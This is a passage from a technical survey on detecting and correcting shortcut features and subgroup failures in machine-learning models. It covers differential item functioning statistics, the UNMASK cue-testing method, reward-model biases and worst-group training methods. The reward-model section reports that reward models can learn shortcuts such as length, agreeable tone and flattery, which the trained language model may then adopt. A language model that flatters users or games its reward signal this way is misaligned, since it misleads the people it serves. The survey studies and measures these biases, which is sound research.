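Small groups also make measures of effect size less useful. In Cichrová and colleagues' simulations with 100 or 200 people per group, about 5% of sound items with uniform DIF tests gave false alarms, and most of those appeared to have large DIF. This is to be expected, since only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample. With 10,000 people per group, the false alarms were nearly all negligible in size, so an analyst could dismiss them. (The groups of 21 and 11 models in the HarmBench audit were smaller than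 any in these simulations.)

Zwick concluded that ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it improved its flagging rules. Yu and colleagues tried *smoothing*, which replaces the irregular counts at each test score with a smoother distribution before the Mantel-Haenszel calculation. Smoothing suits a matching variable with many levels, so it helps little when inputs are matched on a yes-or-no label, which has only two.

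### Empirical Bayes and its cost

An analyst can also use what the other items show. If most items in a test have little DIF, an extreme estimate from a small group is probably exaggerated by chance. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach to Mantel-Haenszel*, built this reasoning into the ETS procedure. They assume that the items' true deltas follow a normal distribution, and that each estimate varies normally around its true value. The method is called *empirical* Bayes because the data supply the distribution of true deltas. The adjusted estimate is

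adjusted delta = w × observed delta + (1 − w) × average delta

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true deltas and s is the standard error of the observed one. A small group has a large s and therefore a small w, which pulls its estimate strongly towards the average. Suppose that the average is 0 and τ is 0.5. An observed delta of −1.6 becomes −1.3 if its standard error is 0.24, and −0.5 if its standard error is 0.75.

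Zwick and Thayer (2002) tested the method in simulations of adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. They found it promising even in extremely small samples, including groups that averaged 117 and 40 members. However, for these samples they judged the method by how stable its estimates were, and an estimate can be stable because the method always pulls it towards the same value.

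The adjustment can hide a fault that is real and extreme. The earlier feature that missed most rare positives had a delta of −6.2 and a standard error of about 1.5, based on 40 rare inputs. With τ at 0.5, w is 0.1 and the adjusted delta is −0.62. The 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to +0.3, so a feature that fails on most of the group's positives would be put in class A with the sound features.

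Kim, Livingston and Lewis found a similar problem in 2011 when they applied empirical Bayes to *equating*, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions of a test. According to the summary in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a bibliography from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, the method improved accuracy for a typical version when 50 or fewer people had taken it, but reduced accuracy for a version that was much harder than the one it was compared with.

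The adjustment pulls the delta too close to zero largely because it assumes a normal distribution, under which a delta of −6.2 is practically impossible when τ is 0.5. An analyst could instead assume that 99% of features come from that distribution and 1% from a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 5. The adjusted delta for the same feature would then be about −4.5. This works better for shortcuts, but the analyst has to choose the 1% and the 5, and a handful of rare inputs is too few to check those choices.

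### Intersections of groups

Some faults affect only inputs with a combination of properties, such as X-rays that come from portable machines and show patients without drains. Ten yes-or-no properties define 59,048 groups if each property can be present, absent or ignored. Of these, 1,024 specify all ten properties. If the properties are independent and each splits the data in half, each of these 1,024 groups holds about 1 input in 1,000. The last row of the table above then applies, and the developer needs about 58,000 labelled inputs.

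*Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) examines what happens when an analyst tests such groups for DIF. Two income levels and three racial categories already allow 19 comparisons: one by income, three by race and fifteen among the six combinations. These tests are not independent, because the same people appear in several of them. If most high-income students in a sample are White, for example, the income and race comparisons involve many of the same people.

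An and Kim simulated 1,000 students taking a 20-question exam and varied how much race and income overlapped. They ran three Mantel-Haenszel tests on one question, comparing Black with White students, low-income with high-income students, and Black low-income with White high-income students. The overlap caused two problems.

When the question had no DIF, the tests tended to give false alarms together, so the Bonferroni correction pushed the chance of any false alarm below the intended 5%. The correction prevents too many false alarms however much the tests overlap, but here it was stricter than necessary, which made real DIF harder to detect.

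The other problem, which An and Kim call *signal interference*, arose when the question was easier for high-income students than for other students of equal ability. The tests by race, and by race and income combined, then gave too many false alarms because they partly compared the same people.

An and Kim's solution is a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates data without DIF to find out what the whole set of tests would produce by chance:

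1. Fit a logistic regression for the question that leaves out group membership.
2. Use it to generate new answers to that question for the same people, keeping their groups and their other answers.
3. Run all the tests on the new data and record the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat this many times. The corrected p-value for a real test is the share of simulated data sets whose smallest p-value is lower than the one observed.

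The simulated data have the same overlaps as the real data, so the correction is no stricter than necessary. In the simulations, the chance of any false alarm was about 5% at every degree of overlap. The analyst deals with signal interference by adding the income difference to the regression in step 1. The simulations then show how large a difference by race would appear if only income mattered.

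This second use requires the analyst to decide beforehand which difference is real. If race and income both matter, the estimate for income includes part of the effect of race, and the test for race becomes too weak. Choosing income because its test was significant also tends to make its estimated effect too large. An and Kim recommend writing down the analysis plan in advance.

The bootstrap also has an advantage for rare groups, though An and Kim didn't set out to test it. It simulates actual counts of right and wrong answers, so it avoids the normal approximation that failed for the group of 39. But it can recover only the power lost to an over-strict correction. The 1,024 complete combinations don't overlap, so Bonferroni loses little power there, and each group still needs enough members.

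### Interactive differences in decisions

A combined group can do badly just because two separate disadvantages add up. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) distinguishes this from *interactive* differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). DAF is interactive when the difference associated with one property depends on another, after matching on the fair attribute. Suppose being a girl halves the odds of a favourable decision, and so does being old for one's school year. If the two effects don't interact, older girls have a quarter of the odds of younger boys. If their odds are only a tenth, the DAF is interactive.

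To test for an interaction between the two group variables, the analyst adds their products to the logistic regression and checks whether they improve the fit. In simulations with four subgroups and effects of −0.45 in log-odds, close to a delta of −1, this test detected the interaction in 80% of samples with 500 people per subgroup and 98% with 1,000. Suk and Han also tried penalised versions of the regression, which shrink small effects to zero, but these detected the interaction in only 44% to 48% of samples with 500 people per subgroup.

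Suk and Han applied the tests to an algorithm that recommends which Colombian pupils should receive conditional cash transfers, payments meant to support schooling. It recommended 59% of the girls who were older than usual for their school year, compared with 74% to 75% of each of the other three subgroups. The poorest pupils had similar chances in all four subgroups, but older girls' chances fell sharply as their families' circumstances improved. With both age groups combined, the rates were 71% for girls and 75% for boys, so a comparison by sex alone would have shown only a small part of the problem. The 389 older girls, about a tenth of the pupils, were enough to detect the interaction, but a group of 1 in 1,000 would have had only four members.

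An analyst can fit one model that contains all the properties and their products instead of testing each combination separately. *Statistical Inference for the Penalized EM Algorithm to Test Differential Item Functioning* (Wang, Liu and Harring, 2023) does this with an L1 penalty on the DIF effects, as in the search for hidden classes. The penalty shrinks real effects as well as spurious ones, as empirical Bayes does. It also provides no valid p-values, and it can select the wrong effects even in large samples if certain conditions fail. The paper therefore adds a separate significance test and a correction for the shrinkage.

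### Ways to get more evidence

The easiest improvement is to start with a better hypothesis about which group fails. A radiologist who already suspects that drains are the problem needs 16 members of that group to detect the fall from 95% to 75%, while a search through 1,000 groups needs 58. The developer can also divide the false-alarm rate unevenly, for example by allowing 4% for the suspected group and 1% for all the others together. Using half of the data to propose groups and the other half to test them helps less here, because each half contains only half of the rare group.

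Once someone can describe a group, the developer can look for its members directly. Suppose an automatic filter, such as a language model that reads radiology reports, finds 80% of a group's members and wrongly selects 1% of other inputs. If the group makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, about 7% of the selected inputs will be members. To obtain 58 members, experts would check about 780 inputs, compared with 58,000 without the filter, though the filter would need to search about 72,500 unlabelled inputs. The main risk is that the filter finds only typical members. If reports mention a missing drain only when it is surprising, the selected patients may differ from the rest of the group.

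Test developers can also write questions specially to test a suspected cause of DIF. *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning* (Schmitt, Holland and Dorans, 1992) distinguishes randomised studies of such questions from studies of existing ones. A model developer could similarly generate images or texts with a property suspected of causing errors. However, a thousand generated inputs can contain much less information than a thousand real ones. If they consist of 100 variations on each of ten scenes, and the errors within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, they contain only about as much information as 20 independent inputs. The model may also respond to traces left by the generator, so a failure on generated inputs still needs checking on real ones.

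Pooling makes better use of the members available. Zwick suggests that better rules for combining data from several sittings of a test would let ETS run DIF analyses in more situations. A developer who labels 10,000 inputs a month could collect 58 members of a 1-in-1,000 group in about six months, if the model and the group stay the same. Pooling related features helps less, because they all respond to the same few inputs. If five features have the same fault and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the number of members needed by only 40%. Averaging can also hide a fault that affects only one feature.

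These methods all need either some members of the group or a description of it, and sometimes the developer has neither. A group that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs is missing from a random sample of 10,000 inputs 37% of the time. If a hospital takes research X-rays only after inserting a drain, untreated patients will be missing from its data however many X-rays it collects. A DIF test then has nothing to compare, and slice discovery has no errors from these patients to cluster. Empirical Bayes would give the missing group the average delta of the others, so the feature would appear to work as well there as elsewhere. The developer could generate X-rays of untreated patients or collect them at another hospital, but only after someone had noticed that these patients were missing.

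## Checking whether a model relies on a suspect feature

Chest drains predict pneumothorax in hospital data, but that doesn't show that a network uses them. Three claims about a suspect cue are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Chest drains |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is associated with the label | Counts of the cue and the label in the data | Most patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and few others do |
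| The cue's relation to the label changes in some group | A comparison of groups, matched on the label | Drains mark 74% of the pneumothoraces in Li and colleagues' data but would mark almost none in a clinic that screens new arrivals |
| The model's output depends on the cue | A change to the cue with everything else held fixed | The network's score falls when someone edits the drain out of the image |

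Drains put a model at risk only if the model relies on them and their meaning changes. DIF tests address the change in meaning. They can also show that a network's score behaves differently for patients without drains, but those patients may differ in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. Testing whether the network relies on the drain requires changing the drain in the image and checking whether the score changes.

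### How UNMASK finds candidate cues

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of check for text classifiers. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Second sentences with words such as "never" tend to contradict the first, but such a word doesn't by itself make the pair a contradiction.

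The search for cues has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any sentence pair.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty rules. Together with the removal of near-duplicates, this reduces 625 rules to 172.
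3. Fisher's exact test checks whether each rule is associated with each label. A rule passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the association is significant after a correction for the number of tests. Both must hold again on the 30% of examples set aside for this purpose.
4. The program drops rules that are very broad or predict poorly, merges those that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten with the best combined score for association, coverage and precision.

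Fisher's test uses exact probabilities, so it suits small counts. For the rule that looks for a negation in the second sentence, the reported rates imply about 158 matches among the 500 held-out contradictions and about 140 among the 1,000 other pairs, an odds ratio of roughly 2.9.

### Testing the model itself

UNMASK next looks at examples where the cue is present but the label isn't the one it suggests, such as pairs with a negation that aren't contradictions. A classifier that relies on negation should still predict "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on examples without the cue. This resembles a DIF test of the classifier's decisions, with the cue defining the groups, and it has the same weakness, because pairs with a negation may be harder for other reasons.

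UNMASK therefore edits the cue out. GPT-4o rewrites the pair to remove the cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The rule's own code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The classifier then scores both versions:

Δp = p(associated label, edited pair) − p(associated label, original pair)

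A cue counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. The table shows five of the ten cues, with the average change for BERT.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.5 | −15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
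| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Both sentences contain absolute words, of opposite meaning | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

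In total, the edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model that does better on MNLI. The results were the same in all three training runs of each model.

Both models learned from the same data, so each cue had the same association with the label for both. But on the same edited pairs, BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points for three cues linked to contradiction, while RoBERTa's fell by less than 3. Analyzing the data alone could not have revealed this difference. The check on examples where the label contradicts the cue didn't reveal it either, because all ten cues passed for both models.

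The negative results are less certain than the positive ones. The cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one that neither model seemed to use, but its reported rates imply that it occurred in only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, and the edits produced just 27 usable pairs for it. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points on this cue was larger than its drop on two cues that tested positive, so the test may have had too few pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate the test's power at 34%, though they also consider it plausible that the cue really isn't used. A fairer comparison of BERT and RoBERTa would subtract one model's change from the other's on each pair and test the average difference.

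### Reliance on a cue that belongs to the label

On two collections of film reviews, UNMASK found strongly associated words such as "terrible" and "superb". Thirteen of these cues occurred often enough to test, but the edits did not confirm that BERT relies on any of them, with an average change of less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express what the label means. A review that stays negative without "terrible" must contain other signs of negativity, which BERT can also detect. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows that the procedure doesn't confirm every strong association.

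In online comments, by contrast, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 67 points, the largest effect of any cue. But insults are arguably part of what "toxic" means, so they may not be a shortcut. Editing the input can show that a model relies on a cue, but whether it should depends on what the label is meant to measure. The same is true of DIF flags that come from mixed constructs.

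### Cues that change meaning in a rare group

UNMASK makes one 2-by-2 table of cue against label for the whole data set. A Mantel-Haenszel test of the same cue instead makes a separate 2-by-2 table of cue against group for each value of the label.

Suppose that a cue means nothing among common inputs but is a strong sign of a positive label in a rare group:

| True label | Common inputs, cue present / absent | Rare inputs, cue present / absent | All inputs, cue present / absent |
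|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 / 900 | 18 / 2 | 118 / 902 |
| Negative | 100 / 900 | 2 / 18 | 102 / 918 |
| Odds ratio of cue and label | 1 | 81 | 1.18 |

UNMASK would use only the last column and discard the cue, because 1.18 is below the cutoff of 1.5. Mantel-Haenszel would compare the groups within each row and get an odds ratio of 0.11, a very large difference. UNMASK would keep the earlier feature that reverses in a rare group, because its overall odds ratio is 190, but that figure doesn't show the reversal.

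Averaging the effects of edits can also hide the problem. In the table, 220 inputs contain the cue and 20 of them are rare. If removing the cue lowered the model's probability by 30 points for those 20 and had no effect on the others, the average drop would be 2.7 points, just under UNMASK's threshold.

A conditional test could fill this gap. The following is a proposal, which Ravuru and Srivastava have not tested:

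1. Collect candidate groups from recorded facts, slice discovery, or UNMASK's other rules, each of which divides the data in two.
2. For each cue and group, run the logistic-regression test for nonuniform DIF, with the cue as the item and the label as the matching variable. In the table, the coefficient of the label-by-group term is ln(81), or 4.4.
3. Keep a cue if it passes Fisher's test, or if the label-by-group term is significant after correction and again on held-out data.
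4. Edit the cue separately inside and outside the group, then compare the average changes.

The 172 rules would form 14,706 pairs for each label, so the correction would be severe. A sample of 5,000 would also contain only about five members of a 1-in-1,000 group. Running the rules takes very little computation, though, so the analyst could use all the training data. The collection of online comments has about 269,000 training examples, which would include about 269 members of such a group.

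The edits also need enough inputs. For the negation cue, the published test results imply that the standard deviation of BERT's change across pairs was about 28 points. With that much variation, detecting an average drop of 8 points at the 1% level with 80% power takes about 150 edited pairs, while detecting a drop of 30 points takes about 14.

### Length and formatting in reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes length, an agreeable tone and flattery as shortcuts that reward models can learn from such pairs. The language model may then learn them too. *Aligning Language Models Towards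 Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model reacted to irrelevant demographic cues in prompts, and that reinforcement learning amplified the bias in the language model's answers.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares accuracy on answer pairs where a cue favours the better answer and pairs where it favours the worse one. The reward model FsfairX chose the better answer 95% of the time when it was longer and 78% when it was shorter. For exclamation marks, the figures were 91% and 71%. Another model, GRM, had a gap of less than one percentage point for length.

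These gaps don't prove that the models rely on length, because pairs in which the better answer is shorter may be harder to judge. Shinoda and colleagues also identified the neurons (under 2% of the total) whose activity correlated most with five cues, and fixed each neuron at its median value. For FsfairX, accuracy on pairs with a shorter better answer rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Either the model also represents length in other neurons, or something else causes most of the gap.

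In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied the length of correct answers to school mathematics problems. They first collected a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length, about 171 and 184 words on average. A language model then rewrote the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often at either length.

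They also removed a "length direction" from the reward models' activations. This direction is a unit vector, p, that points from the average activation for short correct answers to the average for long ones. The corrected activation is h − (p · h) × p, where h is the original activation. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer.

| Reward model | Original correct answer | Lengthened correct answer | Lengthened, without the length direction |
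|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones here, and its 83.7% comes from favouring the long answer. The four newer models wrongly favour short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. An analyst who knew only that length predicts human preferences therefore couldn't tell whether a given reward model favours long or short answers.

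A model's reliance on a feature can also change during training, so an example that encourages a shortcut at one stage may be harmless at another. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited surface features of preferred answers to find training examples on which a reward model was sensitive to those features, then gave those examples less weight. When they measured sensitivity only once, before training, final accuracy was 66.4%, worse than the 69.0% from ordinary training. When they kept measuring it during training, accuracy rose to 73.1%.

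### When an edit changes more than the cue

An edit is a fair test only if it leaves the right answer unchanged. For reward models, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) requires that people would still rank the two answers in the same order. An edit that meets this requirement can still change more than the suspect feature. Fein and colleagues' instruction for lengthening answers also asked for more explanation and additional context, so a reward model might have reacted to padding or to a new mistake. Removing the length direction doesn't show which, because they calculated that direction from answers rewritten in the same way.

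UNMASK's edits have similar problems. A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label, including 45 of the 50 on MNLI. The others changed the meaning subtly, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the label, as on MNLI, and the probability of contradiction correctly fell by 60 points in those pairs, the average would fall by 6 points even if the model did not rely on the cue. That is twice the threshold and close to some of the measured effects. However, RoBERTa's predictions changed little on three of the cues, which makes this explanation less likely for those cues, since a shift in meaning should have affected both models.

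An edit can also remove too little or too much. In one example, about temples in Nepal, the edit replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The rule for negation doesn't list "cannot", so the code reported the negation as gone when it was still there. The same edit removed four of the ten cues at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured change as an upper limit on each cue's individual contribution. That limit would be too low, though, if the model also responded to the remaining negation.

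In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) rewrite text twice to correct for some unintended changes. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with one, but GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions lack the errors, so comparing them correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

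The method gave much smaller estimates of length effects than a plain comparison of long and short answers, including for FsfairX. Some of that model's 17-point gap may therefore come from other differences between the answers. But the correction assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the cue's effect. The first assumption may not hold for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add explanation and shortening it tends to remove some.

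UNMASK could make the same correction by having GPT-4o put the cue back and comparing the two edited versions. A simpler control is to have GPT-4o rewrite similar inputs that never contained the cue. If the classifier's probability falls as much on those, the rewriting is causing the drop.

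## Training methods that protect the worst-off group

DIF tests and slice discovery look for faults, while other methods try to repair them by training a model to work acceptably in every group. Researchers judge these methods by *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. A method can raise worst-group accuracy without identifying which feature was at fault.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

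Most papers on these methods report results on the same two collections of images. One is Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. Its creators pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The other, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual task is to tell whether the person is blond, and the shortcut is gender, because only 6% of the blond people are men. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the size of each group:

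| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

In both Waterbirds and CelebA, the smallest group makes up about 1% of the training images. After ordinary training, average accuracy is above 90%, but recent papers report worst-group accuracy of 63% to 73% on Waterbirds and 40% to 48% on CelebA.

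Average accuracies from different papers are not always comparable. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report 97.3% average and 62.6% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds. The worst group has at least 642 test images, so the plain average over the test images could not exceed 95.9% even if the model were perfect on every other group. They must have weighted the groups differently, probably by their shares of the training data.

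### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all inputs. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Training only on the current worst group would make the model swing back and forth between groups. The algorithm therefore gives each group a weight q, minimises the weighted sum of the group losses, and updates the weights at every step:

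new q for group g ∝ old q × exp(η × loss in g)

The weights always add up to 1, and η sets how fast they change. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2. With η at 0.5, a large value chosen to keep the arithmetic short, the weights become 0.28 and 0.72. The second group keeps gaining weight until its loss falls to the first group's level.

This method can fail when a large network memorises the training data, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Once the network has memorised all 56 waterbirds on land, their training loss is close to zero, so the algorithm stops increasing their weight even though the network still fails on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by strongly penalising large network weights or by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10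 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

Group DRO needs group labels for every training input and for the validation data that developers use to choose settings. It shows which group has the highest loss, but that group may simply be the hardest, such as pedestrians at night.

Wrong labels also cause problems, because mislabelled inputs have high losses too. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. At that rate, the group labelled as waterbirds on land contains about 1,050 landbirds and only 39 real waterbirds. The team's own method still reached 85.3%. It doesn't use the loss to weight training images, and instead gives more weight to those whose features resemble those of validation images from the minority groups.

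### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that an ordinarily trained network usually learns features of both the bird and the background. The fault is then mostly in the last layer, which adds up the features with a weight for each. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, keeps the features and replaces the weights:

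1. Train the network as usual, without any group labels.
2. Take a small set of inputs, preferably new to the network, with equal numbers from every group.
3. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird, so using it does little to improve the regression's fit. Only the inputs in this set need group labels, but the smallest group limits its size. The Waterbirds validation data contain 133 waterbirds on land, so a set balanced across the four groups can have at most 4 × 133 = 532 images.

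The result can depend heavily on which images go into the balanced set. Luo and colleagues drew one balanced set of 728 images from CelebA and got a worst-group accuracy of 62.8%. The published figure of 88.3% comes from a version that repeats the draw many times and penalises large weights.

The method also can't restore information that the network discards before its last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers, and report significant improvements on several benchmarks.

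Of the methods in this section, deep feature reweighting gives the most direct information about individual features, because an analyst can compare each feature's weight before and after the refit. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also maps which parts of an image activate a single neuron. A neuron that responds to water and loses most of its weight is a good candidate for a feature that fails for rare groups. But a reliable neuron can also lose weight if another carries the same information, so the analyst still needs to test the candidate separately.

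### Methods that infer the groups

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first model's mistakes in place of group labels. Developers train a model, collect the training inputs it gets wrong, and train a second model, counting each of those inputs many times (for example, 50). If the first model relies on the background, its mistakes should mostly be birds on the "wrong" background.

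Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how well such mistakes pick out the minority. Let ρ be the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the right label, and ε the share on which the model departs from the shortcut. The minority's share of the errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

When ρ is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε is 0.02, the shortcut fails on 72% of the inputs that get extra weight. If the shortcut fails on only 0.5% of all inputs, that share drops to 20%, and the other 80% are ordinary errors.

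Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but developers normally use some to choose its settings. In figures that Luo and colleagues collected, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA drops from 81.1% to 40.6% when the validation data has no group labels, which makes it no better than ordinary training.

GEORGE, introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), needs no group labels. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the network's features to estimate subclasses within each class, and uses the clusters as the groups for robust optimisation. This raised the accuracy of the worst subclass by up to 22 percentage points. Like Domino, GEORGE clusters inputs by their representations, so it depends on the group's members being close together in the network's feature space.

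In a June 2026 paper, Garg and colleagues build the groups into the model. After a first round of training, their method splits each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. It trains a separate output for each branch and can then split the branches again. When the finished model classifies a new image, the strongest output determines both the class and the branch.

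The hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men, but they also contained many other images. The easy branch for blond people kept 74% of the women, so up to 26% could be in the hard branch. At those rates, the hard branch for the CelebA training data would contain about 1,000 blond men and up to 5,900 blond women. A person who looked through it might not guess that gender was the problem. Garg and colleagues note that the method also fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn.

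*Invariant risk minimisation* needs each training input to be labelled with the environment it came from, such as a hospital. It looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. It extends invariant causal prediction, which selects from a fixed list of features, to features that a network learns. Like that method, it can reject a sound feature just because a class is more common in one environment than in others.

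### Current results

The figures for GEORGE and the branching model come from Garg and colleagues. The others come from Luo and colleagues, who took most of them from the original papers. Luo and colleagues' own method, SAGE, clusters the images, generates new ones for the sparse clusters, and then refits the last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst / average | CelebA, worst / average |
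|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 73.2% / 90.8% | 44.6% / 95.5% |
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | 89.9% / 92.0% | 88.9% / 93.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | A small balanced set | 92.9% / 93.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% / 95.7% | 53.7% / 94.6% |
| Branching model | None | 88.0% / 92.8% | 86.1% / 88.4% |
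| SAGE | None | 89.5% / 93.5% | 85.7% / 90.1% |

Methods without group labels now perform nearly as well as those that use them. The ranking of the best methods is less certain. Garg and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.1% for deep feature reweighting and 90.7% for group DRO, which halves the gap in the table. On CelebA, if blond men are the worst group, the difference between 88.9% and 88.3% amounts to one photograph out of 180.

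### A test with strong shortcuts and little data

These benchmarks are generous in one respect, because their validation data contain 133 or more members of every group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens with far fewer. They used five image collections:

- artificial squares, to sort by brightness, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut
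- CelebA faces, smiling or not, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut
- CelebA faces, blond or not, with gender as the shortcut
- tissue samples, with or without cancer, with the colour tint of each hospital's images as the shortcut
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size as the shortcut.

The experiments used two constructed versions of every dataset except the follicle collection, which was left unchanged. In one version, the shortcut agreed with the label on 98% of the images in both classes, and in the other it was unbalanced in only one class. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so each minority group had eight training and two validation images. The follicle collection had 1,507 images, with at least 93 training images per group.

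On the squares with the shortcut in both classes, models from ordinary training reached 97.5% validation accuracy but 1.8% accuracy on the worst group of a large balanced test set.

Delzer and Bender then tried to repair each model with five methods: group DRO, deep feature reweighting, and three that use explanations of the model's behaviour. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network's response to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

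The table averages results over the nine data sets. Every method that needs group labels received correct ones. "Average group accuracy" is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
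| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine data sets, but did not help on one version of the tissue samples. The comparison also favours CFKD. Bender helped to develop it, and its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data. This teacher gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

The study also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. Deep feature reweighting works best on images that are new to the network, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly, so there were almost no errors to correct. Group DRO started from the faulty model instead of training from scratch. On the follicles, where the network had not memorised the data and there were 93 images from each group, deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%,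 the best result of any method.

### Inferring group labels with SpRAy

Every method in the study except CFKD needs group labels, which developers seldom have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the repairs with labels from *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy). SpRAy maps how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output, then groups images with similar maps. A person inspects the groups and decides which reflect a shortcut.

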